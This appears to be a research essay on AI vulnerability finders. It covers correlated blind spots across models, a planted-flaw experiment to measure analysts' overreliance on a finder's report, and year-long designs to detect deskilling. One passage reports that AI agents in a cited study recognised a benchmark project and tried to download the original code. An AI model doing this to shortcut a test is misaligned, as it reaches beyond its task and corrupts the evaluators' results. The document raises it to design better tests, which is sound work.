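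None of these results shows that people would do better than the finders. Two-thirds of the reviewers in Braz's experiment never found the unchecked quantity, which is also a business logic flaw. If these flaws are hard for analysts as well as for finders, most analysts would catch few of them unaided, so relying on the tool would cause them to miss few more.

### When every team uses the same models

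In Yang's test, all six systems missed 74 of the 132 flaws even when they had the source code. The success rates in the table imply that all six would have missed only about 39 if their misses had been independent. Some flaws are hard for any searcher, and the covariance in Strigini's formula measures this shared difficulty. Language models may also overlook similar flaws because they learn from much of the same material. Agarwal cites research in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, and stronger models' errors overlapped more.

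This makes shared blind spots more dangerous in code than in mammography. Two hospitals that use the same detection software miss cancers in different patients, but two companies that use the same finder on the same library miss the same flaw, as does everyone else who builds on the library. A second company's clean result therefore adds little assurance beyond the first.

Mixing methods helps find more bugs. In Agarwal's work on the file-system library libfuse, a model from another company found three bugs that Claude agents had missed. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) reports that language models and a rule-based scanner found different gaps, although Snyk used its own scanner's findings as the standard. Analysts also add variety, as long as they search in their own way. The developers in Tufano's study did this less when they started from the same AI review.

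### A flaw that the agents had dismissed

The lcms2 flaw that Agarwal's reviewing agents unanimously rejected was an integer overflow, in which a calculation's result is too large for the space reserved for it, so the program stores a wrong number. The agents concluded that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to trigger it and would have no plausible way to deliver one.

Agarwal overrode the decision and had another agent search instead for combinations of values that would trigger the flaw. That agent produced a 4.8-kilobyte file, about 36,000 times smaller. The flaw is now in the public catalogue as CVE-2026-41254, rated medium severity.

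The person in this case doubted a unanimous verdict and asked a better question, but he did not find the flaw or the small file himself. He could question the verdict because the agents had recorded the candidate and their reasons for rejecting it. When a finder never notices a flaw, there is no verdict for a person to overrule. Agarwal suggests that another agent could take over part of this role by arguing for candidates that the reviewers have unanimously rejected.

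### If finders catch nearly everything

Finders are improving so quickly that human skill at finding flaws may soon stop mattering. The security company Forescout used AI to find a flaw that its earlier manual analysis had missed, and Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite researchers. If a finder catches 99 of 100 flaws and an analyst would have caught 40% of the remainder, a company that relies completely on the tool misses 0.4 more flaws per 100 than it would with the analyst. It could reasonably accept that loss and give its analysts other work.

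Analysts have plenty to do besides finding flaws. By late May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A team with a long list of known, unfixed flaws will often do more good by fixing them than by searching for another. The supply of flaws might also run out, although the evidence that Lbath and colleagues cite is mixed. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits.

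The strongest model of its time found almost nothing in curl that earlier tools had missed. This seems to support the objection, but it may mean either that few flaws remain in curl or that the tools all overlook the same ones. Only a searcher who works differently could determine which. If analysts stop searching independently, finders will appear to catch everything even if they miss flaws.

Human skill would also still matter for flaws that depend on what the software is meant to do. A finder can read documentation and infer many of the rules, and future models will probably do this better. But if the owner never wrote a rule down, someone has to decide, for example, whether a manager may read a colleague's invoices. Making such decisions is a narrower skill than auditing code. Once a person has stated the rule, a finder may be able to check every place it applies, so part of the objection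 still holds.

Tools can also become unavailable. When Anthropic ran 50 simulated attack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the model's safeguards blocked every task for users without special approval, and 46 of the 50 for users approved for defensive work only. Searching for flaws is less restricted than attacking. Anthropic lets users of Claude Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, but a company that depends on the tool could still lose access if such rules change. A second finder may be a cheaper backup than human skill, which weakens this reason for preserving that skill. Lbath and colleagues found that models anyone can download caught up within months at finding and confirming flaws.

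The need to check the tool is a stronger reason for analysts to keep their skill. Maintainers had to be able to disagree with the model on good grounds to lower its severity ratings, and so did Agarwal to reverse its verdict. Estimating what a finder misses takes the same ability. But a company doesn't need every analyst to have it. A small group that keeps its skill and regularly searches code the finder has already searched might be enough.

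Two kinds of evidence would support the objection. The first is how well current finders detect flaws that people, including attackers, discovered without AI. These flaws would have to be in private code or too recent for a model to have learned about them. If finders run on the vulnerable versions reported nearly all of them, including the flaws in permissions and business logic, people would have little left to catch. The second is what skilled analysts find when they spend several weeks on code that finders have already searched and whose owners have fixed the reported flaws. If the analysts found nothing serious in program after program, losing their skill would matter much less. But this test needs analysts who can still search well without AI, so companies would have to run it before that skill fades.

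## An experiment with planted flaws to measure overreliance

Researchers could measure overreliance on vulnerability finders directly by planting flaws in several programs, running a real finder to learn which ones it misses, and having analysts audit the programs with and without the finder's report. The main outcome would be the share of these missed flaws that analysts catch. The study would need about 54 analysts for three days each to detect a fairly large drop in that share when analysts have the report.

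### Three ways to audit a program

Each analyst audits three programs on separate days, one under each condition in the table below. Each program has about 10,000 lines, too many to read closely in six hours, so analysts have to choose where to look, as they do at work. Each contains about 12 planted flaws, and the finder misses about four of them.

| Condition | First four hours | Last two hours |
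|---|---|---|
| No report | Analyst searches alone | Analyst searches alone |
| Immediate report | Analyst has the finder's report | Analyst has the finder's report |
| Delayed report | Analyst searches alone, knowing a report will follow | Analyst has the finder's report |

The experiment mainly compares no report with an immediate report. Analysts in every condition get the same instruction to look for vulnerabilities, so that the report does not also serve as a reminder about security.

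Analysts with an immediate report will spend part of the day checking it, so they may catch fewer of the flaws the tool missed just because they have less time to search. The researchers can estimate the effect of this lost time by recording when analysts file each finding. If checking takes two hours, the fair comparison is with what analysts without a report had caught after four hours. Any remaining gap has more to do with how analysts search than with how long they search.

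Tufano and colleagues suggested showing an AI review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments, and the delayed-report condition tests this idea. Analysts may skim if they know the report is coming. Comparing their first four hours with the same hours in the no-report condition would show how much they skim.

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for makers of detection software, suggests a remedy for skimming much like the one Gilbert and colleagues used: withholding the software's output for a random fraction of cases and telling readers only after they have finished the unaided reading. That isn't necessary here because the study has a separate no-report condition. The skimming is also worth measuring, since a company that adopted the procedure would probably see it too.

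### Past flaws or planted ones

The experiment needs known flaws because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in ordinary code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) ran AI detectors on recent real projects and counted warnings and false alarms, but did not measure the share of flaws found.

Real past flaws have the advantage of being accidental, but they are public, so the finder may have learned about them in training. *RustMizan* (2026) tests models on 42 real memory-safety flaws. Its researchers rewrote the code without changing what it did, and the models' overall scores showed no sign of memorisation. But the record of one model's work showed it recalling the flaws' catalogue numbers. Researchers therefore need to read the finder's working as well as its score, and they should also cut off its internet access. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code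 Bases* (2026), AI agents sometimes recognised a public project and tried to download the original code, and failed only because they had no network connection.

Several recent tests of AI systems use planted flaws. *PatchBench* (2026) moves old flaws into the newest suitable version of the same project, then alters the code so that the original fix no longer works. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 tasks with flaws planted in real open-source projects, and withholds 150 of them so that no fix is public. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), experts wrote flaws by hand to resemble real ones for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

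A mixture of flaws would suit this study best, with about half adapted from past flaws and the rest newly written. The new ones would mainly be missing permission checks and other business-logic flaws, which finders often overlook. Planted code can stand out by its style, so the researchers could show a few outside programmers some altered passages and some untouched ones, and ask which are which. If the programmers do better than guessing, the planted code needs rewriting.

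Analysts may also recognise a program, so the researchers should ask about this after each session and discard affected results under a rule they set in advance. Analysts can work from an offline copy of the documentation so that they can't look up the project's known flaws.

### Sorting the flaws with the finder

Before any analyst sees the code, the researchers run the finder on each program as a customer would and save its report. Every analyst who gets a report on that program gets this one. A flaw is tool-missed if the saved report does not include it. Finders give different results from run to run, so some of these misses will be due to chance. The researchers could run the finder ten more times on each program to learn which flaws it almost never catches, then check whether analysts do any worse on those.

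A miss rate of four in every 12 flaws is believable, since the best model in Sinanan-Singh's test missed nearly four in ten. A finder that missed only one flaw in 20 would be harder to study, because a program would need 80 flaws to include four that the finder missed.

The researchers could then make the finder look worse than it is and hide the change, as Alberdi and colleagues did with CAD. Alberdi's set had 60 cases, like each set in the earlier British trial, and 30 cancers, only slightly more than the 15 to 25 in the earlier sets. The number of correctly marked cancers and the rate of false marks were also close to what readers had seen before. The disguise worked fairly well, as eight of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought the new set had no more cancers than the old ones. But it also meant that readers trusted the software because of its earlier performance, which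 it did not match on the new set.

Another option is to delete some real findings from the report, much as Bono reversed an email agent's correct verdicts. The researchers could choose at random which findings to delete for each analyst, which would allow a clean comparison between analysts whose reports include a flaw and analysts whose reports omit it. As in Bono's study, though, the deleted findings are probably easier to catch than flaws the tool misses on its own.

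With a finder that misses a third of the flaws, neither trick is necessary. Analysts can first practise on two other programs where it misses the same share, and see the full list of flaws afterwards, which gives them a fair basis for deciding how much to trust it. If they still neglect the code it didn't flag, a misleading reputation can't be the reason.

The FDA advises against choosing cases by how the software performs on them. This makes sense for a study of the software's overall benefit, because a test filled with its failures would make it look less useful than it is. In this experiment, the researchers would report results separately for flaws the tool found and flaws it missed, so the proportion of each would not directly bias either result, though it could still affect how analysts behave.

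### Assigning analysts and programs

Radiologists in a crossover study read the same images with and without the software's output. They see the output for half the images in the first session and for the other half in the second. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that the radiologists forget what they saw. An analyst who has spent a day on a program and found a missing ownership check will probably remember it for much longer than four weeks, so no analyst in this study should see the same program twice.

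The researchers prepare six programs and give each analyst three of them, one for each condition. With 54 analysts, each program appears nine times under each condition, so an unusually hard program can't put one condition at a disadvantage. Nine analysts follow each of the six possible orders of the conditions. The plan for *Helpful or Harmful?*, the experiment on fixing vulnerabilities with AI, also uses a balanced crossover, and its researchers ran a small pilot first.

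Testing the same people under every condition is more efficient than using separate groups. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, compare the two approaches for a study of two types of heart scan. The study would need eight radiologists and 2,144 readings if every radiologist read every scan of both types, but 20 radiologists and 2,700 readings if each type had a separate group. A crossover that uses different programs keeps only part of this advantage, because analysts' results also vary with the code they receive.

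The main risk is that one session affects the next. An analyst who uses the finder on Monday may search less carefully without it on Tuesday, which would make the finder's effect look smaller. Budzyń and colleagues suspected a similar problem in colonoscopy trials. A gap of at least a week between sessions may help. The researchers should also compare the conditions using only each analyst's first session, which no earlier session could have affected. That leaves 18 analysts per condition, too few for a firm answer but enough to reveal a large discrepancy.

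The researchers would need to recruit extra analysts to allow for dropouts. Tufano and colleagues assigned 120 reviews and got 96 back. At that rate, the researchers would need to sign up about 68 analysts to end with 54.

This study should pay analysts for each real flaw they find, with more for serious ones, and deduct something for each false report. Bono paid analysts partly for accuracy and partly for speed, but a speed bonus here would reward people for skipping code the finder did not flag. Bono also excluded 13 analysts whose scores were too low to reflect a serious attempt. In this study, any rule for excluding people must be set before the results come in.

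### Scoring the reports

A flaw counts as caught only if the analyst files a report that identifies the faulty code and explains what an attacker could do with it. A vague warning about the right file does not count. In the British CAD trial, about one in seven apparently correct recalls were for the wrong feature, and a looser rule here would similarly credit analysts who had reported something other than the planted flaw.

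Two people score each report without knowing its condition. Someone else should first rewrite the reports in a standard form, because phrases copied from the finder would reveal the condition. The scorers should mostly agree if the rules are clear. In Tufano's experiment, two researchers scored the reviews independently and disagreed on only three of 72.

Analysts will also find real flaws that nobody planted. Researchers found 23 unreported vulnerabilities while building and running *MobileCybench* (2026), a test based on 13 Android apps. DARPA's contest gave teams credit for such flaws if they could demonstrate them, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025). In this study, a panel of three outside analysts would judge every unexpected report, again without knowing which condition it came from. If the panel confirmed a flaw, the report would no longer count as false, and the researchers would tell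 the software's maintainers.

The main outcome should not include these extra flaws. The researchers learn of one only if somebody finds it, so the list of extra flaws depends on how well the analysts searched, while the set of planted flaws is the same regardless of how anyone performs.

### Why catches need a matching count of false reports

The share of flaws an analyst catches means little without a count of false reports, because an analyst who reported every function in a program would catch every flaw. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* describes 28 radiologists who read the same 200 mammograms. Those who read mammograms routinely caught 85% of the cancers and the others caught 84%, but the routine readers correctly cleared 66% of the healthy women, compared with 56% for the others.

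The number of false reports per program is a more useful measure of false alarms in code than specificity, the usual measure in radiology. Specificity suits images because each woman either has cancer or does not. But if a program has 400 sound functions and an analyst wrongly reports ten of them, specificity is 97.5%, which sounds excellent even though ten false reports could waste days of a maintainer's time. For images that may contain several abnormalities, the FDA describes a similar measure, a plot of sensitivity against the number of false marks per set of images.

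To draw such a plot for code, the researchers need to know about suspicions that analysts decided not to report. Each analyst would list every suspicion, decide whether to file it, and then rate it from 0 to 100. The FDA recommends the same order for radiologists, who would make a firm decision about the patient before giving a rating. The list would also help explain the misses. If analysts with the finder's report list a flaw but don't file it, they have probably raised their threshold for filing or taken the flaw's absence from the report to mean that the code is safe. If they never list it, they may not have examined that code.

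Software in the code editor can record which functions an analyst opened and for how long. Tufano and colleagues used such a tool to time their reviewers. In this experiment, it could show whether an analyst opened the flawed function. It can't show whether the analyst read the function attentively, but an analyst who never opened it can't have read it.

The last secondary outcome is confidence. Tufano's reviewers rated theirs from one to five, but there is no way to check whether a rating of four is too high. Analysts could instead estimate how many serious flaws remain in the program after their audit. The researchers know how many planted flaws each analyst missed, so they could tell whether the finder's report makes analysts too optimistic.

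### Analysing the results

The basic unit is a single judgement, meaning one analyst's success or failure on one planted flaw. For the main comparison, the researchers would fit a mixed model to these judgements:

logit P(catch) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × report + *b*₂ × found + *b*₃ × report × found + session + analyst + flaw

Here logit P is ln[P/(1 − P)], the logarithm of the odds. "Report" is 1 if the analyst had the finder's report from the start and 0 if they had none. "Found" is 1 if the finder reported the flaw and 0 if the finder missed it. The session term allows for practice or fatigue over the three days.

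The most important coefficient is *b*₁, the effect of the report on whether analysts catch flaws the tool missed. If analysts catch 50% of these flaws without a report and 35% with one, *b*₁ is roughly −0.62, so the report cuts the odds of a catch by almost half. The report's effect on flaws the tool found is *b*₁ + *b*₃.

The interaction, *b*₃, shows whether the report affects the two kinds of flaw differently, but it does not measure harm. Suppose the report raises catches of tool-found flaws from 65% to 95% and leaves catches of tool-missed flaws at 50%. The interaction would be large and highly significant even though the report did no harm. Researchers who looked only at the interaction could mistake a useful finder for a harmful one.

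The analyst and flaw terms are random effects, which means the model treats the analysts and flaws in the study as samples from larger groups. Some analysts catch more than others and some flaws are harder than others, so 216 judgements by 54 analysts on 24 flaws contain less information than 216 unrelated judgements would. A model that ignored this would give too narrow a confidence interval. The model should also let the report's effect vary between analysts and between flaws.

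Radiologists handle the same problem with multi-reader multi-case methods. The most common one calculates an accuracy score for each reader under each condition, then estimates how much of the variation comes from the readers, from their different responses to the software, and from the cases they all read. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used this method to compare how well readers' ratings separated malignant lumps from benign ones, and used mixed models for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Mixed models suit the vulnerability study better because its main outcome is yes or no and each analyst sees only some of the code.

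A study needs more data if its conclusion has to hold beyond the people it tested. In Hillis and Schartz's example, five radiologists would need to read scans from 126 patients if the conclusion only had to hold for those five, and from 213 patients if it had to hold for other radiologists and other patients. A company testing its own small team might accept the narrower conclusion, but a study meant to inform the whole profession needs the wider one.

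### How many analysts the study needs

Suppose analysts catch 50% of tool-missed flaws without a report and 35% with one. They would be losing 30% of their catches, somewhat less than the 35% that Bono's analysts lost and more than the 20% in Taplin's mammography study. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements needed in each condition is

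(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167

This assumes that all the judgements are independent, but judgements by the same analyst are not. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.1, which would mean that analysts' true catch rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If each analyst judges eight tool-missed flaws, the researchers have to multiply the number of judgements by a design effect of

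1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7

That gives about 283 judgements per condition, or 36 analysts in each of two separate groups.

In a crossover, each analyst judges four of the eight flaws with a report and four without. Skilled analysts do well in both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If an analyst's results are as closely related across conditions as within one, the design effect falls to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and 38 analysts are enough. But some analysts will rely on the report more than others, which weakens the relationship. If the correlation across conditions is only 0.05, the design effect is

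1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 − 4 × 0.05 = 1.1

and the study needs 46 analysts.

Differences in difficulty between flaws mostly cancel out too, because each flaw appears equally often in both conditions. The report's effect may also vary from flaw to flaw, and averaging out that variation requires more flaws rather than more analysts. To detect a 15-point difference, the estimate needs a standard error of about 5.4 points. If the effect varies between flaws with a standard deviation of 10 points, then 24 flaws contribute 10/√24, or about 2 points, to that error. To keep the total error at 5.4 points, the study needs about 17% more judgements, which brings it to 54 analysts.

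| Design | Judgements per condition | Analysts in total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, eight tool-missed flaws each | 283 | 72 |
| Crossover, analysts respond alike to the report | 150 | 38 |
| Crossover, analysts respond differently | 183 | 46 |
| The same, and the effect varies among 24 flaws | 214 | 54 |

With eight different flaws instead of 24, the study would need 77% more judgements instead of 17% more. If the standard deviation were also 15 points instead of 10, no realistic number of analysts would be enough. More flaws are therefore worth paying for, as well as more analysts. Spreading the flaws over more than six programs would also help, since the report's effect may depend on the program.

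These correlations are guesses, and a pilot with about ten analysts would give only rough estimates of them. Hillis and Schartz's free program calculates sample sizes for five standard designs, but not for this crossover. Researchers should therefore simulate the study under several assumptions before choosing a sample size.

The number of judgements needed also depends on the size of the loss and the difficulty of the flaws. If the catch rate fell only from 50% to 40%, the study would need 385 independent judgements per condition instead of 167. If analysts caught just 20% of the flaws unaided and lost the same 30% of their catches, it would need about 610. Very easy flaws are not much use either. In the British CAD trial, 18 of the 60 cancers were recalled by every unaided reader, so the software couldn't have improved the results for those cancers.

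Senior analysts could help choose flaws of medium difficulty. The six senior readers who reviewed the cancers in Alberdi's study also estimated how many of their colleagues would recall each one, and their estimates correlated strongly with the actual results (0.84). But flaws chosen this way may be easier than the ones finders actually miss. The study would then show how much analysts can lose by relying on a report but overstate how much they lose at work. Researchers should include some hard flaws and report those results separately.

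Even with 54 analysts, the 95% confidence interval would extend about ten points on either side of the result, so a finding of no difference could not rule out a loss of several points.

### Mapping who is helped and who is harmed

An average could again hide gains for some analysts and losses for others. Povyakalo and colleagues showed such differences on a contour plot of CAD's estimated effect, with the cancer's difficulty on one axis and the reader's skill on the other. The largest estimated gain, about nine points, was for a slightly below-average reader on a fairly easy cancer. The largest estimated loss, about 22 points, was for the most skilled reader on a cancer that half the readers missed without CAD.

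The vulnerability study could produce two such maps, one for flaws the tool found and one for flaws it missed. A flaw's difficulty would be the share of analysts who missed it without a report. The researchers should measure skill with a short, separate audit before the study. If they used the no-report session to measure it, analysts who got lucky in that session would look skilled, and their ordinary results with a report would make the report look harmful.

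The skill score also needs to change. Povyakalo's score used specificity to penalise false alarms, so careless analysts would lose almost no points for false reports. A better score would be the number of flaws caught minus a fixed penalty for each false report.

The map would be much rougher than the original because only nine analysts would judge each flaw without a report, whereas fifty readers judged nearly every cancer in the British trial. If four or five of the nine catch a flaw, its true catch rate could easily be 30% or 70%. The researchers should choose any cutoffs between easy and hard flaws in advance and treat the map as a source of ideas for a larger study.

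### How an experiment differs from ordinary work

Reader studies usually have a much higher share of cases with disease than a clinic does, because otherwise they would need an enormous number of cases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, half of the 500 cases were cancers. Twelve serious flaws is also unusually many for a 10,000-line program, and analysts who find several in the first hour will expect more.

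According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, readers in a well-designed study should not know how common the disease is among the cases. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, researchers told readers to expect more cancers than usual but not how many. Analysts could get a similar warning about flaws. The number of tool-missed flaws should also vary between programs, perhaps from two to six, so that analysts don't learn to stop searching after a fixed number.

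The study probably underestimates reliance because its code contains so many flaws. An analyst who knows that flaws are plentiful has good reason to search the code the finder didn't flag. But flaws are rarer at work, and as with rare cancers, unaided analysts may catch a smaller share of them there and so have fewer catches to lose. The percentage of catches lost is therefore more likely to hold outside the study than the loss in percentage points.

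People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The FDA notes that radiologists may read differently when no patient's treatment depends on the result. They might be less careful, but analysts who suspect that the study is about the finder's mistakes will be more careful. To make this suspicion less likely, the researchers can truthfully tell analysts that they are studying how people audit code with and without AI, and explain the rest afterwards. If some analysts' employers keep editor logs, the researchers could check whether those analysts open more unflagged files in the study than at work.

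The finder will be out of date by the time the study is published. During the British research, the maker of the CAD software released at least two new versions, but Alberdi and colleagues used cases processed by the old one so that the software would behave as readers expected. Here, a saved report likewise keeps the finder's output fixed. The share of flaws the finder misses will soon be wrong for newer models, but how analysts treat unflagged code should change more slowly, though they may search it less as finders improve.

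When a new version of the AI vulnerability finder comes out, the researchers can run it on the same programs and see which of the 24 planted flaws it still misses. They already know how often unaided analysts catch each flaw, so they can estimate how many catches could still be lost to overreliance. They would have to repeat the experiment with new participants to learn how analysts behave with the new version's report.

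Both steps depend on keeping the flaws secret. The FDA discourages makers from reusing test cases after retraining their software. Where reuse is unavoidable, it recommends strictly controlling who sees the cases and limiting how often anyone uses them. The researchers could publish three of the six programs so others can check their work, and hold back three for later versions. They would also need a written promise from the finder's maker not to train on the code, since the finder receives all six programs when it first searches them.

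## Follow-up studies to measure deskilling

An experiment lasting a few days can measure overreliance but not deskilling. To detect deskilling, researchers need to test analysts without the AI finder before they start using it and again after months of use, and compare them with similar analysts who used it less or not at all.

### What a single session can show

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. In the larger of two such experiments, the group that had had access to the assistant solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for the others.

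The session took about 15 minutes, and people are unlikely to forget how to multiply fractions in that time. Those who used AI may have been less warmed up than the others, who had just worked through eleven problems by themselves, or may have got used to quick answers. *Borrowed or kept?* describes a similar drop in reasoning 20 minutes after a writing session in which people had to adopt an AI's output. People who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did not fall below those who never used it.

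Effects like these could build up with daily use or disappear by the next morning. A follow-up study should therefore wait more than an hour after analysts close the finder before testing them. Researchers could randomly assign analysts to be tested either one day or two weeks after they last used it. A drop in performance that appears after one day but not after two weeks is probably a temporary habit.

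### Choosing a design

| Design | Alternative explanations it excludes | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test before and after adoption | Some analysts were always better than others | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Test before, during and after a period of use | The same, plus a lasting outside change, if skill falls and then recovers | Ordinary learning over the same months |
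| Introduce the tool to teams at different times, in random order | The same, plus trends that affect every team | Wrong assumptions about how quickly the effect develops |
| Randomly assign some analysts to regular tool-free work | Initial differences between groups and trends that affect everyone | Both groups may lose skill |

A before-and-after study is the cheapest design and the weakest. *Augmentation or erosion* lists season, changes in the mix of patients and general trends as possible explanations for the decline in the Polish colonoscopy study. A security team faces similar confounders, such as a new product written in an unfamiliar language.

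Withdrawing the tool, as the Norwegian colonoscopy study did, helps rule out outside causes. If unaided skill falls while analysts use the finder and recovers after they stop, an outside cause would have to come and go on the same schedule. But everyone goes through the phases in the same order, so experience gained along the way can hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues call this the "time effect". Also, few companies would give up a working finder for several months.

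A stepped-wedge design introduces the tool to different teams at different times. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* describes a workplace example that randomly assigned 11 contact centres to five starting schedules. All teams eventually get the tool, which makes it easier to persuade managers to accept the design. Random order matters because managers might otherwise give the tool to their keenest team first. With few teams, chance could also put the keenest first, and Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, suggest grouping or matching similar teams before randomising.

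Researchers have to separate the tool's effect from the effect of time because, as *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* points out, results without the tool come, on average, from earlier dates than results with it. This is especially hard with deskilling because it presumably grows with use. In the invented example below, a team loses 2 points in its first half-year with the finder and another 8 in its second.

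| Unaided catch rate | First half-year | Second half-year | Third half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 50%, no finder | 48%, finder | 40%, finder |
| Team B | 50%, no finder | 50%, no finder | 48%, finder |

A standard analysis assumes that the finder has the same effect from the day it arrives. It compares the gap between the teams when only team A has the finder with the average gap when both teams have it or neither does. Team A is level with team B in the first half-year, when neither has the finder, 2 points behind in the second, when only team A has it, and 8 points behind in the third, when both do. The gap in the first and third half-years averages 4 points, which is 2 more than in the second, so the analysis would attribute a 2-point gain in team A's skill to the finder, even though both teams had only lost skill.

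Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, warn that estimates can have the wrong sign. Estimating a separate effect for each length of use avoids this error but makes the estimates much less precise. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, found that this approach commonly requires a sample 1.5 to 3 times as large, and often much larger. They recommend considering parallel groups when the long-term effect matters most, as it does here.

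A study can randomly assign half the analysts to work without the finder for, say, two days a week, while the rest use it as usual. Companies that adopted a finder long ago can run this study even though they can no longer measure skill before adoption. New code and new versions of the finder affect both groups alike. The drawback is that the study compares heavy use with lighter use. If two days a week without the finder are not enough to preserve skill, both groups will decline and the difference between them will understate the loss.

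### A year of quarterly tests

Suppose several companies agree to run this design for a year. Every analyst audits a program without the finder five times, once at the start of the year and once at the end of each quarter. Each program contains ten planted flaws, built and scored as in the overreliance experiment.

The researchers need five programs of similar difficulty, and can check the difficulty by testing the programs on analysts outside the study. Because the match will never be exact, a fifth of each group audits each program in every round, so an unusually hard program lowers the average equally in every quarter. Analysts may also tell colleagues about a program they have finished, which would raise later scores and hide a decline. To detect this, the researchers can hold back a sixth program until the final round and see whether analysts do noticeably worse on it than on the others.

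The tests also give analysts practice, which may preserve the skill being measured. To check for this, the researchers could randomly select some analysts in each group to skip the middle three of the five audits. If those analysts do worse on the last audit than colleagues who took all five, the testing has helped preserve the skill.

Suppose that after a year, analysts who regularly work without the finder still catch 50% of the flaws, while those who always use it catch 40%. As calculated for the overreliance experiment, a study needs about 385 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall. If each analyst judges ten flaws and the correlation between an analyst's judgements is again 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the study needs 385 × 1.9 / 10, or about 73, analysts per group.

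Baseline scores reduce this number, because part of the variation at the end comes from analysts who were better to begin with. How much they help depends on their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. For *n* flaws and a correlation of *ρ*, reliability is

*r* = *nρ* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

or 0.53 for ten flaws. If analysts keep roughly the same ranking over the year, adjusting for the baseline multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*², or 0.72.

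| Unaided audits used in the comparison | Analysts per group |
|---|---|
| One at the end | 73 |
| One at the start and one at the end | 53 |
| Two at the end | 56 |
| Two at the start and two at the end | 30 |

Running two audits a few weeks apart at both the start and the end of the study would cut the number of analysts needed from 146 to about 60. Averaging the four quarterly audits helps less. If skill drops in the first quarter and stays down, averaging requires only 47 analysts per group, without baseline scores. But if skill declines steadily to 40%, the average fall over the year is just over six points, and detecting it requires about 122 analysts per group. The middle audits are more useful for showing when a decline begins.

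These figures don't account for variation among flaws and programs or for analysts who drop out. If a fifth of the analysts change jobs during the year, a study that needs 73 per group has to start with about 91.

Few companies employ that many people who audit code, so firms would have to pool their analysts. Ten firms with 15 analysts each would be enough for the simplest version. The researchers should randomise analysts within each firm, so that differences in code, pay and management affect both groups equally. Someone outside the firms should hold the scores. Analysts who think their employer will see their scores have a reason to prepare for the tests or refuse to take them, and companies have a reason to withhold bad results.

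Smaller effects would be hard to detect even in a pooled study. If the tool-free days prevent only half the loss, the groups end up five points apart, and researchers using one final audit would need about 290 analysts per group to detect that difference. With 30 analysts per group and four audits each, the 95% confidence interval would extend about seven points on either side of the result, so a finding of no difference would not rule out a real decline.

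Colonoscopy researchers have met the same limit. Pedersen and colleagues planned their study around a change in the detection rate from 30% to 35%, which requires about 1,370 examinations in each phase by the usual formula. They had more than that in total, but fewer in each of the two experience groups, which they analysed separately.

### Telling lost skill from lower effort

A lower score after a year could reflect lost skill or lower effort. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two by letting people skip problems and counting the skips. Their third experiment used reading questions instead of fraction problems.

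| Test without AI | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, and weak participants could solve enough of them with the AI's help. The second experiment used a pretest to avoid this, but its difference in skipping could be due to chance.

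In the second experiment, participants who had been given the AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83%, so skipping accounts for only part of the gap. Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign of low persistence, independent of ability, but people also skip problems they can't do, and a careless wrong answer counts as an attempt. Participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, so the experiments can't show whether paying for correct answers would have closed the gap.

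A study could test directly whether effort explains part of the gap between the groups by paying analysts a bonus for each real flaw they find in randomly chosen audits. If the bonus narrows the gap, effort accounted for some of it. Researchers could also use search logs to see whether analysts have changed how they work, for example by stopping after three hours of a six-hour audit or opening half as many files as they did a year earlier. Such changes can occur whether or not their skill has declined.

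After the audit, the researchers could also show each analyst 20 short pieces of code, half of them flawed, and ask which are unsafe. An analyst who recognises a missing permission check in this test, but never opened the file that contained one during the audit, has trouble knowing where to look. An analyst who reads flawed code in the test and judges it safe may have lost the ability to recognise the flaw, or never had it.

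How heavy users recover can also help show whether they lost skill or changed their habits. At the end of the year, the researchers could give half of the heavy users a one-hour reminder of how to search systematically and the other half several days of practice with feedback, then test everyone again. If the reminder works as well as the practice, the analysts had mostly changed their habits. If only practice restores their scores, they had probably lost skill.

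### Newcomers

Newcomers may never build the skill, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". Their scores can still rise. Suppose junior analysts who work without a finder catch 20% of planted flaws at first and 35% a year later, while those who use one go from 20% to 25%. A before-and-after study of the finder's users would show a five-point gain. Researchers would need the comparison group to see that those users ended the year ten points behind.

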